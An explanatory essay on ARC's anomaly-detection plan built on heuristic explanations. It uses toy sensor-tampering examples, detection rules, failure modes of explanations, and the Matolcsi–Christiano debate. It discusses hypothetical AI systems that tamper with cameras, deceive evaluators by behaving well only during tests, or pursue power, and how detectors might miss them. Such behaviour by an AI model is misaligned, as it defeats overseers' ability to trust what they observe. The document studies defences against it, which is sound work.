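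Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, objected that a deceptive model's strategic reasoning also affects its outputs on trusted data, and so belongs to π. Christiano's answer resembles Xu's point about the date check. If the model's reasoning on trusted data always ends in a decision to tell the truth, a sub-explanation can drop the reasoning by replacing that decision with a constant. It still explains the trusted outputs, but it doesn't account for a lie on a new input.

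### Two sensors and a tamperer

In a small example, a camera and a pressure plate both give the reading $s+t$, where $s$ comes from the diamond and $t$ from tampering. On the trusted data, $s = \pm 1$ and $t = 0$ with probability 0.999, and otherwise $s = 0$ and $t = \pm 1$. The two signs are equally likely.

The behaviour to explain is that the sensors agree. Each reading averages 0, so an estimator that treats them as independent would expect their product to average 0 as well. Its true average is 1, because the product is

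$$(s+t)^2 = s^2 + 2st + t^2.$$

On the trusted data, $s$ and $t$ are never both nonzero, so the middle term is zero. The $s^2$ term contributes 0.999 of the average and the $t^2$ term contributes 0.001. A complete explanation includes both terms, and there are four ways to keep or drop them. With a tolerance of 0.01, a sub-explanation must account for at least 0.99 of the average.

| Terms kept | Share of trusted average | Allowed at ε = 0.01 | Share explained if s = 1, t = 0 | Share explained if s = 0, t = 1 |
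|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s^2$ and $t^2$ | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $s^2$ only | 0.999 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| $t^2$ only | 0.001 | no | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

Only the top two rows count. When the diamond produces the readings, both rows explain them fully, so the minimum is 1 and the input passes. When tampering produces the readings, the sub-explanation with only $s^2$ explains nothing, so the minimum is 0 and the detector flags the input. The readings are identical in the two cases. If the loss rule used the complete explanation, it would correctly predict that the sensors agree on the tampered input, and would miss the anomaly.

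### Choosing the tolerance

In this example, any tolerance from 0.001 up to just under 0.999 gives the right answers. Below 0.001, the detector can't drop the $t^2$ term, so it misses tampering. At 0.999 or above, it can also drop the $s^2$ term, so it flags normal inputs.

A practical value for ε could come from Xu's argument about a million trusted inputs, in the interview with Filan. The argument also implies that bad behaviour under the same conditions can't be much more common than one case in a million, so a tolerance of a few millionths might be enough. But this only works if somebody would have noticed bad behaviour among the million inputs, and people don't notice sensor tampering. For tampering, the developers' confidence has to come from how they collected the data, for instance from having made tampering very difficult at the time.

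Setting ε very high to be safe also makes the detector flag inputs with rare but good reasons, because it can't distinguish those reasons from bad ones. If the reasons are separate and only one is active on $x^*$, the rule amounts to flagging every input whose reason accounts for at most ε of the trusted behaviour. ARC imagines a tolerance of one in a billion and a model with a billion equally important types of object permanence. A diamond that appears safe because of type 79927168 then looks as suspicious as one that appears safe because of tampering.

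ARC calls such false alarms mild and manageable, but its example, taken literally, has a false alarm rate of 100%. Each trusted input depends on a single type, and dropping that type causes exactly the permitted loss of one in a billion. Any smaller tolerance ε would remove all of these false alarms. However, ε can separate tampering from the good reasons that should pass only if tampering is rarer than every one of them.

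ARC's other remedy is to have the AI propose a distribution of plans in which the reasons the diamond appears safe occur about as often as they normally do. Presumably the detector would then test the distribution as a whole. Any one sub-explanation could leave out only a billionth of the normal reasons, so it would still explain almost all of the plans.

### Why the parts have to be like terms of a sum

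The rule also depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, and warns against anything like a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad. In the two-sensor example, dropping a term removes its contribution on every input, so the detector can't drop $s^2$ for only the input in question. Dropping it would remove 0.999 of the trusted average.

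A freely trained classifier could exclude any single input and still explain practically all of the trusted behaviour. Suppose an ordinary input with $s=1$ and $t=0$ has the time stamp 14:03:07 on a certain day. A classifier could accept the $s^2$ term at all times except that one. It would then explain nothing on this input, so the minimum would be 0. The same trick works for any input, so the detector would flag everything. ARC's post describes the danger differently, saying that a free choice would always allow a plausibly good reason that does explain the instance. That would make the test useless if the detector took the best case and let an input pass whenever some candidate explained it. Because the detector takes the worst case, the test would instead be useless because a free choice could exclude any instance.

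The two differ in degree. A sum of a billion tiny terms, each active on only a few inputs, gives the detector almost as much freedom as a classifier would. This is the problem with the billion types of object permanence. An explanation therefore has to be coarse enough that each good mechanism covers a sizeable share of the trusted data, but fine enough that tampering has its own term.

ARC acknowledges that real explanations won't split into separate reasons whose probabilities add up. For example, contributions can be negative. Suppose one mechanism adds 0.4 to the average product of the readings and another subtracts 0.4. Dropping both leaves the trusted average unchanged, so the tolerance allows it, and an input that depends on the first could set off a false alarm. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem for estimators in general. Suppose an argument computes all the positive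 terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. They ask whether the estimator should just add up the positive terms or should detect that the argument is one-sided. They leave the question open, which is a difficulty for a rule that searches for the least favourable selection of terms.

### From averages to single inputs

Both rules need a number for a single input, either the estimated loss on $x^*$ or the share of its behaviour that a sub-explanation covers. In the two-sensor example, the formula is simple enough to read this number off. An estimator for averages doesn't automatically provide it. For example, the means and covariances in covariance propagation describe a whole distribution of inputs.

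Treating $x^*$ as a distribution with only one possible value fails because, for a computation made of additions and multiplications, the estimate then equals the true result whatever π contains. Every variance and covariance is zero and each mean is the actual value, so passing the means forward is the same as running the model. For the tampered input, the estimate would be 1 even with an empty explanation. This treatment also violates the requirement that individual estimates average out to the estimate for the average, which is 0 with an empty explanation.

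A useful estimate must depend on the actual values on $x^*$, but only through the relations that π contains. If the detector instead used the estimate for the average on every input, then with only the $s^2$ term the estimate would be 0.999 for both the tampered input and the normal one.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, set out mathematics that could help with this. Take two quantities with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ on the trusted data, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their values on one input. Their product splits into

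$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2(x_1-\mu_1) + \mu_1(x_2-\mu_2) + \big[\mathrm{Cov} + w(x_1,x_2)\big],$$

where Cov is their covariance on the trusted data and

$$w(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2) - \mathrm{Cov}$$

is called a Wick product. The terms outside the square brackets require only the two averages and the two values taken separately. The covariance is the average effect of the relation between the quantities, and the Wick product is how far this particular input departs from that average effect.

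A detector could keep the square brackets only when π tracks the relation between the two quantities. MacLeod and colleagues prove that Wick products of any number of variables average to zero, so the estimates for individual inputs average to the estimate for the average, as they should.

In the two-sensor example, take the sub-explanation that tracks only the relation of $s$ to itself. Both averages are zero, so only the square brackets remain. On the tampered input $s=0$, and the estimate is

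$$0.999 + (0 - 0.999) = 0.$$

On the normal input it is $0.999 + (1 - 0.999) = 1$. The general procedure therefore gives the same values as the table.

The procedure must also handle combinations that never occurred in the trusted data. If $s$ and $t$ are both 1, each sensor reads 2 and the product is 4. The $s^2$ and $t^2$ terms each account for a quarter of that, and the other half comes from $2st$, which was always zero in the trusted data. The detector can drop both $t^2$ and $2st$, so the minimum is 0.25. Whether that counts as low depends on the cut-off.

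In the discussion of ARC's post, Christiano says that Wick products and cumulant propagation gave ARC a clearer sense of how to attribute an effect to part of a heuristic argument. Extending this to a deep network is harder because the inputs to later layers are computed by earlier ones. Using the actual values of those inputs can reintroduce the contribution of a dropped mechanism through the next layer, while using estimates may let errors build up from layer to layer. In 2022, ARC was working on the easier case of detecting backdoors in models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the output varies on the training set.

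Networks also compute functions other than products. MacLeod and colleagues generalise the decomposition to any function by taking some of its inputs from $x^*$ and drawing the others at random from a reference distribution. Each term measures how much the actual values of a particular group of inputs matter. A function of 20 inputs has over a million such groups, so the method is practical only if most terms are negligible. The paper provides proofs and code but doesn't test the decomposition as an anomaly detector.

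If the explanation is an activation model, another possible fix is to score the activations instead of estimating the loss on a single input. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that a detector might flag anomalous behaviour because a layer's activations are out of distribution under such a model. A natural score is the surprise of the activations in bits, summed over the layers, and the detector would flag inputs that score much higher than the trusted ones. In the two-sensor example, the values $s=1$ and $t=0$ have probability 0.4995 and carry about 1 bit of surprise, whereas $s=0$ and $t=1$ have probability 0.0005 and carry about 11 bits. But if the activation model describes only the two readings, both inputs score 1 bit, because their readings are the same.

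This score is easy to calculate but has little to do with why the output looks good. Suppose the network also represents the weather outside the vault, which affects neither sensor and so contributes nothing to the product of the readings. Rare weather could add 10 bits to the score, but it would not affect the result under the sub-explanation rule. Neyman makes the same objection to outlier detection on activations generally. At least in its naive form, it gives every direction in activation space equal weight, although some directions influence the model's behaviour far more than others. Neyman adds that such a method may work reasonably well if anomalousness is a linear function of the activations, but that it might not be. ARC hopes to look for outliers only among the features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted data, which again requires an explanation that contains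 the right features.

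## What do gaps and errors in the explanation do to the alarms?

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how each error in the explanation affects the alarms. Suppose a model can make the diamond appear safe through four separate mechanisms, and exactly one operates on any given input. On the trusted data, mechanism A accounts for 0.70 of the behaviour, B for 0.25, C for 0.049 and T for 0.001. A, B and C are harmless, but T is tampering. The developers don't know which mechanism is which, but they are confident that tampering makes up less than a hundredth of the trusted data, so they set the tolerance ε to 0.01.

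Under the sub-explanation rule, the detector looks for parts of the explanation that it can drop while still covering almost all of the trusted behaviour. If π describes all four mechanisms correctly, the detector may drop any set of them whose shares add up to at most 0.01. Only T has a small enough share, so the detector flags every input that depends on T and lets everything else pass.

### Missing mechanisms

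Now suppose the search never finds C. Nothing in π then accounts for inputs that depend on C, so the detector flags all of them. It still catches tampering, but it also raises false alarms on the 4.9% of ordinary cases that depend on C.

The developers can notice this gap before they use the detector. They know how the model behaves on the trusted data and can compare that with the estimate from π, which covers only 0.951 of the behaviour. They can infer from the shortfall that something is missing, but not what it is or whether it's harmless.

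A gap also raises the question of what the tolerance is a share of. If a sub-explanation has to cover 0.99 of the whole behaviour, even the complete π fails, and the rule has no candidates to choose from. ARC's version for separate reasons avoids this problem because it asks for 0.99 of whatever the listed reasons cover together. Here that is

$$0.99 \times 0.951 \approx 0.941,$$

which leaves about 0.0095 for the detector to drop, still plenty for T. But this allowance shrinks as the gap grows. If π included T but covered less than a tenth of the behaviour overall, the allowance would fall below 0.001, and tampering would pass. So gaps mostly cause false alarms, but an enormous gap can cause missed anomalies too.

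If T is the missing mechanism, the gap does no harm. π covers 0.999 of the behaviour but doesn't account for tampered inputs, so the detector correctly flags them. An explanation only has to cover the harmless mechanisms.

Explanations that researchers find by hand are often incomplete, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research. For example, researchers may find that a certain layer retrieves facts about Paris but miss other pathways that contribute to the same answer. They then can't easily tell whether the layer is enough to produce the behaviour or is only one of several mechanisms that produce it jointly. If a detector relied on an explanation that covered 80% of ordinary cases and none of the rest, it would raise a false alarm on one ordinary input in five.

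### Mechanisms that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose instead that π covers everything but combines A and T into one mechanism, with a share of 0.701. The detector can't drop something that large, so every tampered input passes. There are no false alarms, and the shares still add up to 1, so the comparison that exposed the missing C doesn't detect this error.

Merging T with B or C would have the same effect, because each alone exceeds the tolerance. If T instead shares a term with a harmless mechanism of, say, 0.005, the detector can drop the combined 0.006, so it catches the tampering but also flags the harmless inputs that the term covers.

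Experiments with causal scrubbing provide a parallel. This technique tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing internal values with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. If it is, the average loss shouldn't change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tried the technique on small artificial computations whose true structure was known. One hypothesis described a group of steps as a single step with the same result. This was too coarse to identify the actual mechanism, but it received a perfect loss of 0, just like the exact description. (Random answers had a loss of 0.49.)

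*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) confirms that this follows from the method, which only swaps values that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The paper's tests can distinguish the two descriptions, but only if they restrict how a hypothesis may translate the network's internal values, for instance by allowing only linear translations. A restricted format might similarly prevent some harmful merging in heuristic arguments, but this is speculative because the experiments didn't involve a heuristic estimator or an anomaly detector.

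The opposite error is to divide a mechanism too finely. Suppose π describes C as ten separate parts with a share of 0.0049 each, and each part explains different inputs. The detector can drop any one part, and it will drop whichever one explains the current input. It therefore flags every C input, and the false alarm rate is 4.9% again, even though π covers everything and each part is accurate.

This failure appears suddenly when C is divided into five equal parts instead of four. With four, each part has a share of about 0.012, so the detector can't drop any and raises no false alarms. With five, each has a share of 0.0098, and the detector flags every C input. Dividing C is much less harmful if all the parts work together on each input. If ten equal parts each contributed a tenth of the result, the detector could drop at most two, and the rest would still explain 80% of the behaviour. Most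 sensible cut-offs would not flag such an input.

ARC's billion types of object permanence are the extreme case, where every part of the explanation is small enough to drop. The billion types could be real and the explanation perfectly correct, so a more accurate search wouldn't solve the problem. If the developers can't lower the tolerance, they would need a good reason to treat many of the types as one mechanism.

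In the discussion of ARC's post, Christiano imagines a heuristic argument that treats two cases separately. He asks for a general method that would either find an efficient way to tell the cases apart or find a better argument that covers both and shows they were never fundamentally separate. Such a method could settle whether the ten parts of C belong together, but Christiano had no formal way to approach the problem.

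Xu doubts that there is always a definite number of mechanisms to find. In the interview with Filan, Xu expects a "layered mess" in which one thing splits into two, which then interact with a third. If so, there may be no uniquely correct way to divide the model's behaviour. But a detector needs only a division that separates tampering from the harmless mechanisms and in which the harmless parts are larger than the tolerance.

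Christiano also suggests that the detector might get around bad divisions by testing an input against all explanations that account for the trusted behaviour, and not only against parts of a single π. The detector could then catch the tampering if any of those explanations separated T from A, but it could also flag C if any of them divided C into small enough parts. Christiano therefore suggests this option only if it doesn't introduce false alarms, and lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems that ARC would have to solve.

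### Errors that cancel out

A total of 1 doesn't guarantee that π has found every mechanism. Suppose π omits C but overstates A's share as 0.749. The shares add up to

$$0.749 + 0.25 + 0.001 = 1,$$

and the gap seems to have disappeared. But there is still nothing in π that accounts for a C input, so the detector still raises false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary cases. The error is obvious on individual inputs, where π explains 107% of the behaviour when A is at work and none of it when C is. Only the average looks right.

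*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs this kind of cancellation in one of its examples. A program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Causal scrubbing tests the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter by replacing it with the last number from another list. A quarter of the replacements lower the total by 2, which corrects the mistake. Another quarter raise the total by 2, which makes the error 4, and the remaining half leave the error at 2. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect result.

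The writers note that the losses on individual inputs would have revealed the problem, and recommend looking at those instead of the average. They don't claim to know how often such cancellation happens in trained networks, but it is more likely when the model performs badly, because a false hypothesis then has more room to offset its failures on some inputs with improvements on others. The score can still be useful. In another of their experiments, they tested 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program added four digits, and the more of the computation a hypothesis got wrong, the worse its score was.

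Errors in the shares can also hide tampering. Suppose π includes all four mechanisms but gives A a share of 0.69 and T a share of 0.011. The total is right, but T appears too large to drop, so tampering raises no alarm. When A is active, π explains 98.6% of the behaviour, and few people would investigate a discrepancy that small.

The most extreme case is an explanation that consists of one measured fact, such as "the sensors agree". This is an empirical regularity, which π records without deriving it from anything simpler. The explanation has no parts to drop and covers all of the trusted behaviour. It also covers every new input on which the sensors agree, including those where tampering makes them agree. The detector therefore never raises an alarm, false or correct. For this purpose, recording the fact is equivalent to merging all four mechanisms.

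### What changes under the loss rule

The loss rule uses all of π, so it misses tampering whenever π includes T, as it did with the two sensors. The sub-explanation rule can still work when π includes the surplus argument T, because T's share is smaller than ε, so the rule can drop it.

ARC describes the estimate in the loss rule as based only on the facts necessary to explain the low average loss. T is arguably unnecessary, since π covers 0.999 of the behaviour without it, but a search that minimises total surprise may still include it. Suppose that each trusted input without an explanation adds one bit of surprise. In a set of 10,000 inputs, leaving T unexplained would add about 10 bits, so an argument that covers T reduces the total only if it takes fewer than 10 bits. In a set of a million inputs, the argument can take up to 1,000 bits. Under these assumptions, collecting more trusted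 data of the same quality makes the search more likely to include tampering in the explanation, and makes the loss rule more likely to miss it.

The loss rule has an advantage when π divides C too finely. It uses all ten parts, so it correctly predicts a low loss on every C input and raises no false alarm. Each explanation in the table includes T unless otherwise noted.

| Explanation | Share covered | Sub-explanation rule | Loss rule |
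|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 1 | Catches T | Misses T |
| T missing | 0.999 | Catches T | Catches T |
| C missing | 0.951 | Catches T, false alarms on C | Misses T, false alarms on C |
| T merged with A | 1 | Misses T | Misses T |
| C divided into ten parts | 1 | Catches T, false alarms on C | Misses T |
| C missing, A overstated | 1 | Catches T, false alarms on C | Misses T, false alarms on C |
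| One measured fact | 1 | Misses T | Misses T |

Developers could use the two rules together to diagnose a false alarm. If both rules flag a harmless input, π probably lacks the mechanism behind it, and the search has to continue. If only the sub-explanation rule flags it, π contains the mechanism but in pieces that are too small. A tolerance of 0.004 would then solve the problem, because the detector could still drop T but none of the ten parts of C.

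### What clean data can reveal

The best simple test is to run the finished detector on trusted inputs that the search hasn't used. If C is missing, too finely divided or hidden by an overstated A, the detector will flag about one in twenty of them, even when the total share is 1. A hundred inputs should be enough to reveal the problem, because the chance that they include no example of C is $0.951^{100}$, or about 0.7%.

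The same test gives almost no information about merged mechanisms. If the fresh inputs contain no tampering, neither a perfect detector nor one that merges T with A will raise any alarms.

Outlier detection in statistics has a similar asymmetry. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to turn any score for strangeness into a detector with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose the developers score 999 clean inputs and want false alarms on at most 1% of new ones. They flag a new input only if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. A new clean input is equally likely to have any rank, so the limit holds however bad the score is. But the method does not guarantee that the detector will catch outliers. If the scores were random numbers, it would catch only about 1% of the tampering.

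This procedure also cannot make up for a missing C. Let the score be the share of the behaviour that the least favourable sub-explanation leaves unexplained. With C missing from π, inputs that depend on C or T score 1 and all others score 0, so no threshold can separate C from T. To reduce the false alarm rate from 4.9% to 1%, the developers would have to raise the threshold until a score of 1 no longer set off an alarm, and they would then miss all the tampering. If they instead flagged a random subset of the inputs that score 1, they would catch only about a fifth of the tampering.

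So far the fresh inputs have been completely clean, but in the example one trusted input in a thousand involves tampering. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) analyses this problem for experiments that look for unknown particles. If a few outliers get into the reference data, the detector usually becomes less sensitive, but its false alarm rate stays within the limit. In the four-mechanism example, T accounts for 0.1% of the trusted inputs. Even with a correct π, developers who wanted alarms on at most 0.05% of those inputs would have to put the threshold above T's score, and the detector would then miss all tampering.

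The guarantee on false alarms can fail if someone contaminates the data deliberately, if the outliers that get in have low scores, or if they affect the training of the score itself. The last case is a problem for learned search, which uses the trusted data to find the explanation and therefore to define the score. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) presents removing the outliers as the ideal solution, but points out that labelling a large dataset by hand is often impractical. Labelling is even harder with sensor tampering, because a tampered input looks just like a clean one.

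Clean data are also less informative about harmless mechanisms when there are many rare ones. Xu's estimate of about one false alarm per million inputs, given a million trusted ones, is right for a single mechanism. If it occurs with probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ trusted inputs and then appears on the next one is

$$p(1-p)^n,$$

which is never more than about $0.37/n$. But these chances add up. With a million trusted inputs and 10,000 rare mechanisms, the false alarm rate could be as high as 0.37%. With ARC's billion equally common types, a million inputs would leave at least 99.9% of the types unseen, and nearly every new input would set off an alarm. Xu's estimate therefore depends on the model having few mechanisms compared with the number of trusted inputs.

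Xu also describes how people could correct such errors over time. They start with a list of the mechanisms that occurred in training, flag everything else, inspect the flagged cases, and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. In the example, a single inspection could be enough to add C and remove all of its false alarms. However, the inspectors have to open the vault to find out what really happened. If they only watch the camera footage, they will conclude that a tampered input is harmless too, and add T to the list.

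This process can't correct a merged mechanism, because the detector never flags anything for people to inspect. To discover that T is merged with A, the developers need an input they know involves tampering. They could tamper with a camera themselves and see whether the detector flags it. If it doesn't, they have found a serious error. If it does, π separates this kind of tampering from the harmless mechanisms, but another kind could still be merged with one of them.

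### When tampering is rare

Tampering may be much rarer in use than in the trusted data. Suppose it occurs once in 100,000 inputs, that C is missing, and that the detector uses the sub-explanation rule. The detector catches the one tampered input, but it also produces

$$0.049 \times 99{,}999 \approx 4{,}900$$

false alarms. Only one alarm in about 4,900 is real. If each takes ten minutes to inspect, the work takes more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks for one person. And if the inspectors lose patience and start dismissing alarms without opening the vault, they will probably dismiss the real one as well.

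For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Together, the harmless mechanisms missing from π could then account for at most 0.001% of ordinary behaviour. If the explanation covered 99.9% of ordinary behaviour, there could be about 100 false alarms for each real one.

Setting the threshold of a detector this precise also takes a lot of clean data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* notes that with $n$ clean inputs, the smallest p-value a new input can receive is roughly $1/n$. To guarantee a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, the developers would therefore need about 100,000 clean inputs. About 11,000 would be enough if they accepted that only one alarm in ten would be real. Both figures are minimums and assume that the score can separate tampering from everything else.

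How much false alarms matter depends on how people use the detector. In ARC's original proposal, it filters the plans that an AI system considers for protecting the diamond. Nobody has to inspect the rejected plans, so losing 4.9% of the harmless ones may not matter when there are plenty of others. But a detector without C rejects every plan that depends on C, and in some situations those may be the only plans that work.

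Only one in 100,000 candidate plans involves tampering, but missing it is more dangerous than that rate suggests, because the system picks the plan with the highest score rather than a random one. If the single tampering plan makes the diamond look safest and π merges T with A, the detector will let that plan through and the system will choose it.

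## Why might the search leave out or misstate what matters?

The four-mechanism example included errors without explaining how a search would make them. A real search would make such errors through how it chooses what to explain, which arguments it keeps, and how much it can read from the weights. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher who left ARC in January 2025 after losing confidence in its plan, wrote a detailed critique of this part of the plan. Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, but the plan had changed by then.

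### Facts that need no explanation

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, follows "Barack" with "Obama". This has causes outside the network, such as the result of the 2008 election and whatever led to it, which an explanation drawn from the weights can't include. Matolcsi calls the pattern an empirical regularity and thinks the search should record it without trying to explain it further.

But throughout the tests, the model also behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and a search could record this pattern just as easily. The explanation would then cover all of the good behaviour without distinguishing an honest model from one that behaves well only because it expects a test. The detector would miss the anomaly, as it would with the single measured fact "the sensors agree".

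A standard that is too strict causes the opposite error. If the search may record only what it can derive, it will leave out "Obama", which it can't derive, and harmless inputs that depend on it will set off alarms.

Matolcsi wanted a formal language in which "Obama" works roughly like an axiom, while good behaviour in tests breaks down easily into smaller claims. For a deceptive model, the smaller claims might be that it wants power and that pretending to be good during tests helps it get power. Matolcsi did not see how to get from ARC's activation models to such a language.

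One defence of ARC's plan begins with ordinary training, which already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, gradient descent leads a network to memorise names but compress "apples fall" and "pears fall" into something more general, without anyone telling it which to do. If explanations were scored in a way that mirrored training, the search might treat as given only what training had treated as given. In that case, a deceptive model's good behaviour wouldn't count as given, because the model computes it from other things.

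Training selects for performance, but explaining a deception may not help predict the model's performance or make the explanation shorter. The search would therefore need an extra incentive to explain the deception, one that training never needed.

### Running out of budget

While Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was for the score to reflect how important each fact was, without a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The search would have a compute budget, set as a percentage of training compute, and would explain the easiest and most important things first. ARC hoped the search would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Deciding where the effort should go is the problem of capacity allocation.

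Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has not learned any connection between them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use its limited compute to rederive Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model's behaviour. It could continue this way indefinitely, because there are always more connections that the model hasn't learned. Anything the search doesn't reach is either left unexplained, which causes false alarms, or covered by a single coarse fact, which can hide an anomaly.

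Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate the model's reasoning from the outside world so that the search explains only the reasoning. Some facts about the world also matter for safety. For example, to estimate how likely a model is to encounter a signal for a coup, the explanation needs the model's own picture of where it will be used. The model's reasoning may also contain many patterns whose causes the model doesn't represent, just as people don't know the causes of much of their own psychology.

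ARC usually answered that the explanation needs to know only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise. One of the networks ARC was studying finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and asking what such a network knows makes little sense.

Another idea was to start from the catastrophe and work backwards. It assumes that developers have a program that reliably decides whether a proposed action is catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. This checker might be a weaker, trusted model that deliberates for a very long time. ARC would treat the untrusted model and the checker as one long computation, and look for an explanation of why its output is so rarely "catastrophic". The search would need to explain only the parts of the untrusted model that affect the checker's answer, so it could skip gravity unless gravity affected that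 answer. However, ARC had no method for tracing the answer back to those parts, and no firm reason to think that a trusted model stays trustworthy through very long deliberation.

### What ARC changed in 2026

In reply, Christiano distinguishes computation from data instead of asking what is important. The search must explain everything purely computational, and may take facts as given only if they describe data from an unknown source.

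In chess, for example, ARC had previously been willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about the game. Christiano came to think this was dangerous, because a rule that allows this might also allow "the model tells the truth" to be accepted as a brute fact. Under the new rule, the estimator should be able to work out from the computation how much less likely a chess model is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than someone who simply plays out a lot of games.

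The rule also prevents good test results from counting as an explanation. ARC gives the example of a function with $n$ input bits, for which a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Without evidence of a structural reason, its new estimate should be only

$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it has learned about those 100 inputs and no others. If 1 stands for good behaviour, a perfect record in 100 tests says almost nothing about the rest.

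Facts about the data have to be measured, because no analysis of the weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC's 2026 account justifies treating the data differently from the model on the grounds that gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped nature that way. The exception is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading training examples.

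A small example combines the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a model squares its input, and the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1. If we estimate the model's average output by running it on $T$ sampled inputs and averaging the results, the expected squared error is $6/T$. Alternatively, we can use the samples only to estimate the mean input, then calculate the average output as the square of that estimate plus 1. For large $T$, this reduces the error to about $4/T$, and it doesn't assume that the model's behaviour on the samples is typical.

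The reply also removes the competition for space within the explanation, since the budgeted estimator now absorbs the unstructured detail.

Christiano argues that "the model behaves well when asked" isn't a simple fact about the data. It could be a fact about the data if somebody had generated inputs at random and thrown away every input on which this particular model misbehaved. But a description of that process has to include the whole model, so a learning system that prefers simple hypotheses would never choose it. "Obama", by contrast, takes only a tiny set of parameters. Sometimes there is nothing simpler to find, for instance if the data come from a function picked at random.

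This is an improvement for closed systems such as chess programs, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained pattern a regularity. But it requires every structured pattern in the computation to have an explanation, and *Returning to ARC* presents this as one of the two bets the plan rests on. Matolcsi's most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC had found no simple argument for it. If a network relied on a pattern like that, the search would leave a gap in the explanation, and the new rule would not allow ARC to fill it with a brute fact. Christiano accepts that the changes make the plan look a lot more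 ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Christiano says the problem of allocating capacity also arises in modeling the data, because somebody still has to decide which facts about the data to model. ARC would like them to be roughly the facts that the AI itself has learned. It proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the AI's loss, which Christiano expects to capture at least everything the AI could have learned. The search might also capture more than that. For example, a preference for simple facts could lead it to unify apples and the Moon under one law, although gradient descent on a limited budget might stop at about the same point as the AI did.

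A simple fact, such as "the sensors agree", can also hide the distinction that matters. A good model of the data would derive the agreement from the diamond, but a poor one would just record it. Christiano's argument about complexity doesn't help here, because this fact isn't about the AI.

These questions are hard to postpone. In the discussion of Matolcsi's critique, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid empirical regularities, because any model with potential alignment problems will have learned from real data. Using a second network to generate the inputs would make the problem formal, but that network would also have to learn from real data. ARC says the problem has become a series of bounded technical questions, though ARC has spent very little time on them. *Returning to ARC* counts separating the environment from the computation among the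 most ambitious goals, which Christiano gives about a 10% chance of success before AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

### Explanations by purpose

Most people who expect to find food in a shop rely on knowing that it employs fairly competent people whose job is to fill the shelves, and know nothing about its suppliers. Matolcsi thinks that explanations of an AI's behaviour will need similar steps, because in a world full of people and other agents there is often no other concise way to explain events.

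The danger is an explanation that relies only on the AI's purpose and competence. For the vault, it might be that the AI wants the camera to show a diamond and is very competent, so the camera shows one. This is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. When the AI is honest, its plan keeps the diamond in place and the camera records it. The explanation leaves out the diamond's presence in the vault, which is the step that tampering removes, so the detector misses the anomaly.

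Surprise accounting might even favour the explanation by purpose, because the more reliably an AI reaches its goal, the less surprise is left for a detailed account of its methods to remove. Suppose that explanation takes 100 bits to state and gives each good output a 99% chance, while a detailed account of the locks, the diamond and the camera takes 2,000 bits and makes every good output certain. On a million trusted inputs, all with good outputs, the explanation by purpose leaves about 14,500 bits of surprise, so the detailed account has the lower total. But if the AI is competent enough for the chance to be 99.99%, only about 144 bits of surprise remain, and the explanation by purpose has the lower total, at about 244 bits against 2,000.

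The 2026 rule doesn't allow this shortcut for the AI itself. The AI's goals are part of its computation, so the search would have to derive them from the weights, along with the steps that lead from the goals to the picture. Even then, the search could explain the wrong thing. The vault's AI chooses plans by how good the predicted footage looks, so a correct explanation of that choice covers both honest plans and tampering. The search has to explain why the predictor predicts good footage for a given plan, rather than why the system chose the plan.

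The rule doesn't help much with other agents. If the AI hires guards or builds a second AI to do the job, the explanation may again have to rely on their goals and competence. Matolcsi points out that the explanation then can't be used to tell whether they achieve the goal legitimately. Christiano agrees that the developers would be uncertain about a second AI, and adds that the first AI would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to give both human and AI researchers good alignment techniques, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors.

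### Arguments chosen for their effect

Correct arguments can move an estimate away from the truth by chance, as the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ did. If someone chooses the arguments for their effect, the error can be very large. For example, a sum of 10,000 terms, half of them 1 and half of them −1, is 0. An estimator with no information about the individual terms also starts at 0. If someone then presents 5,000 arguments, each correctly calculating one of the positive terms, the estimate rises to 5,000, although a random sum of this kind would rarely be more than a few hundred away from 0.

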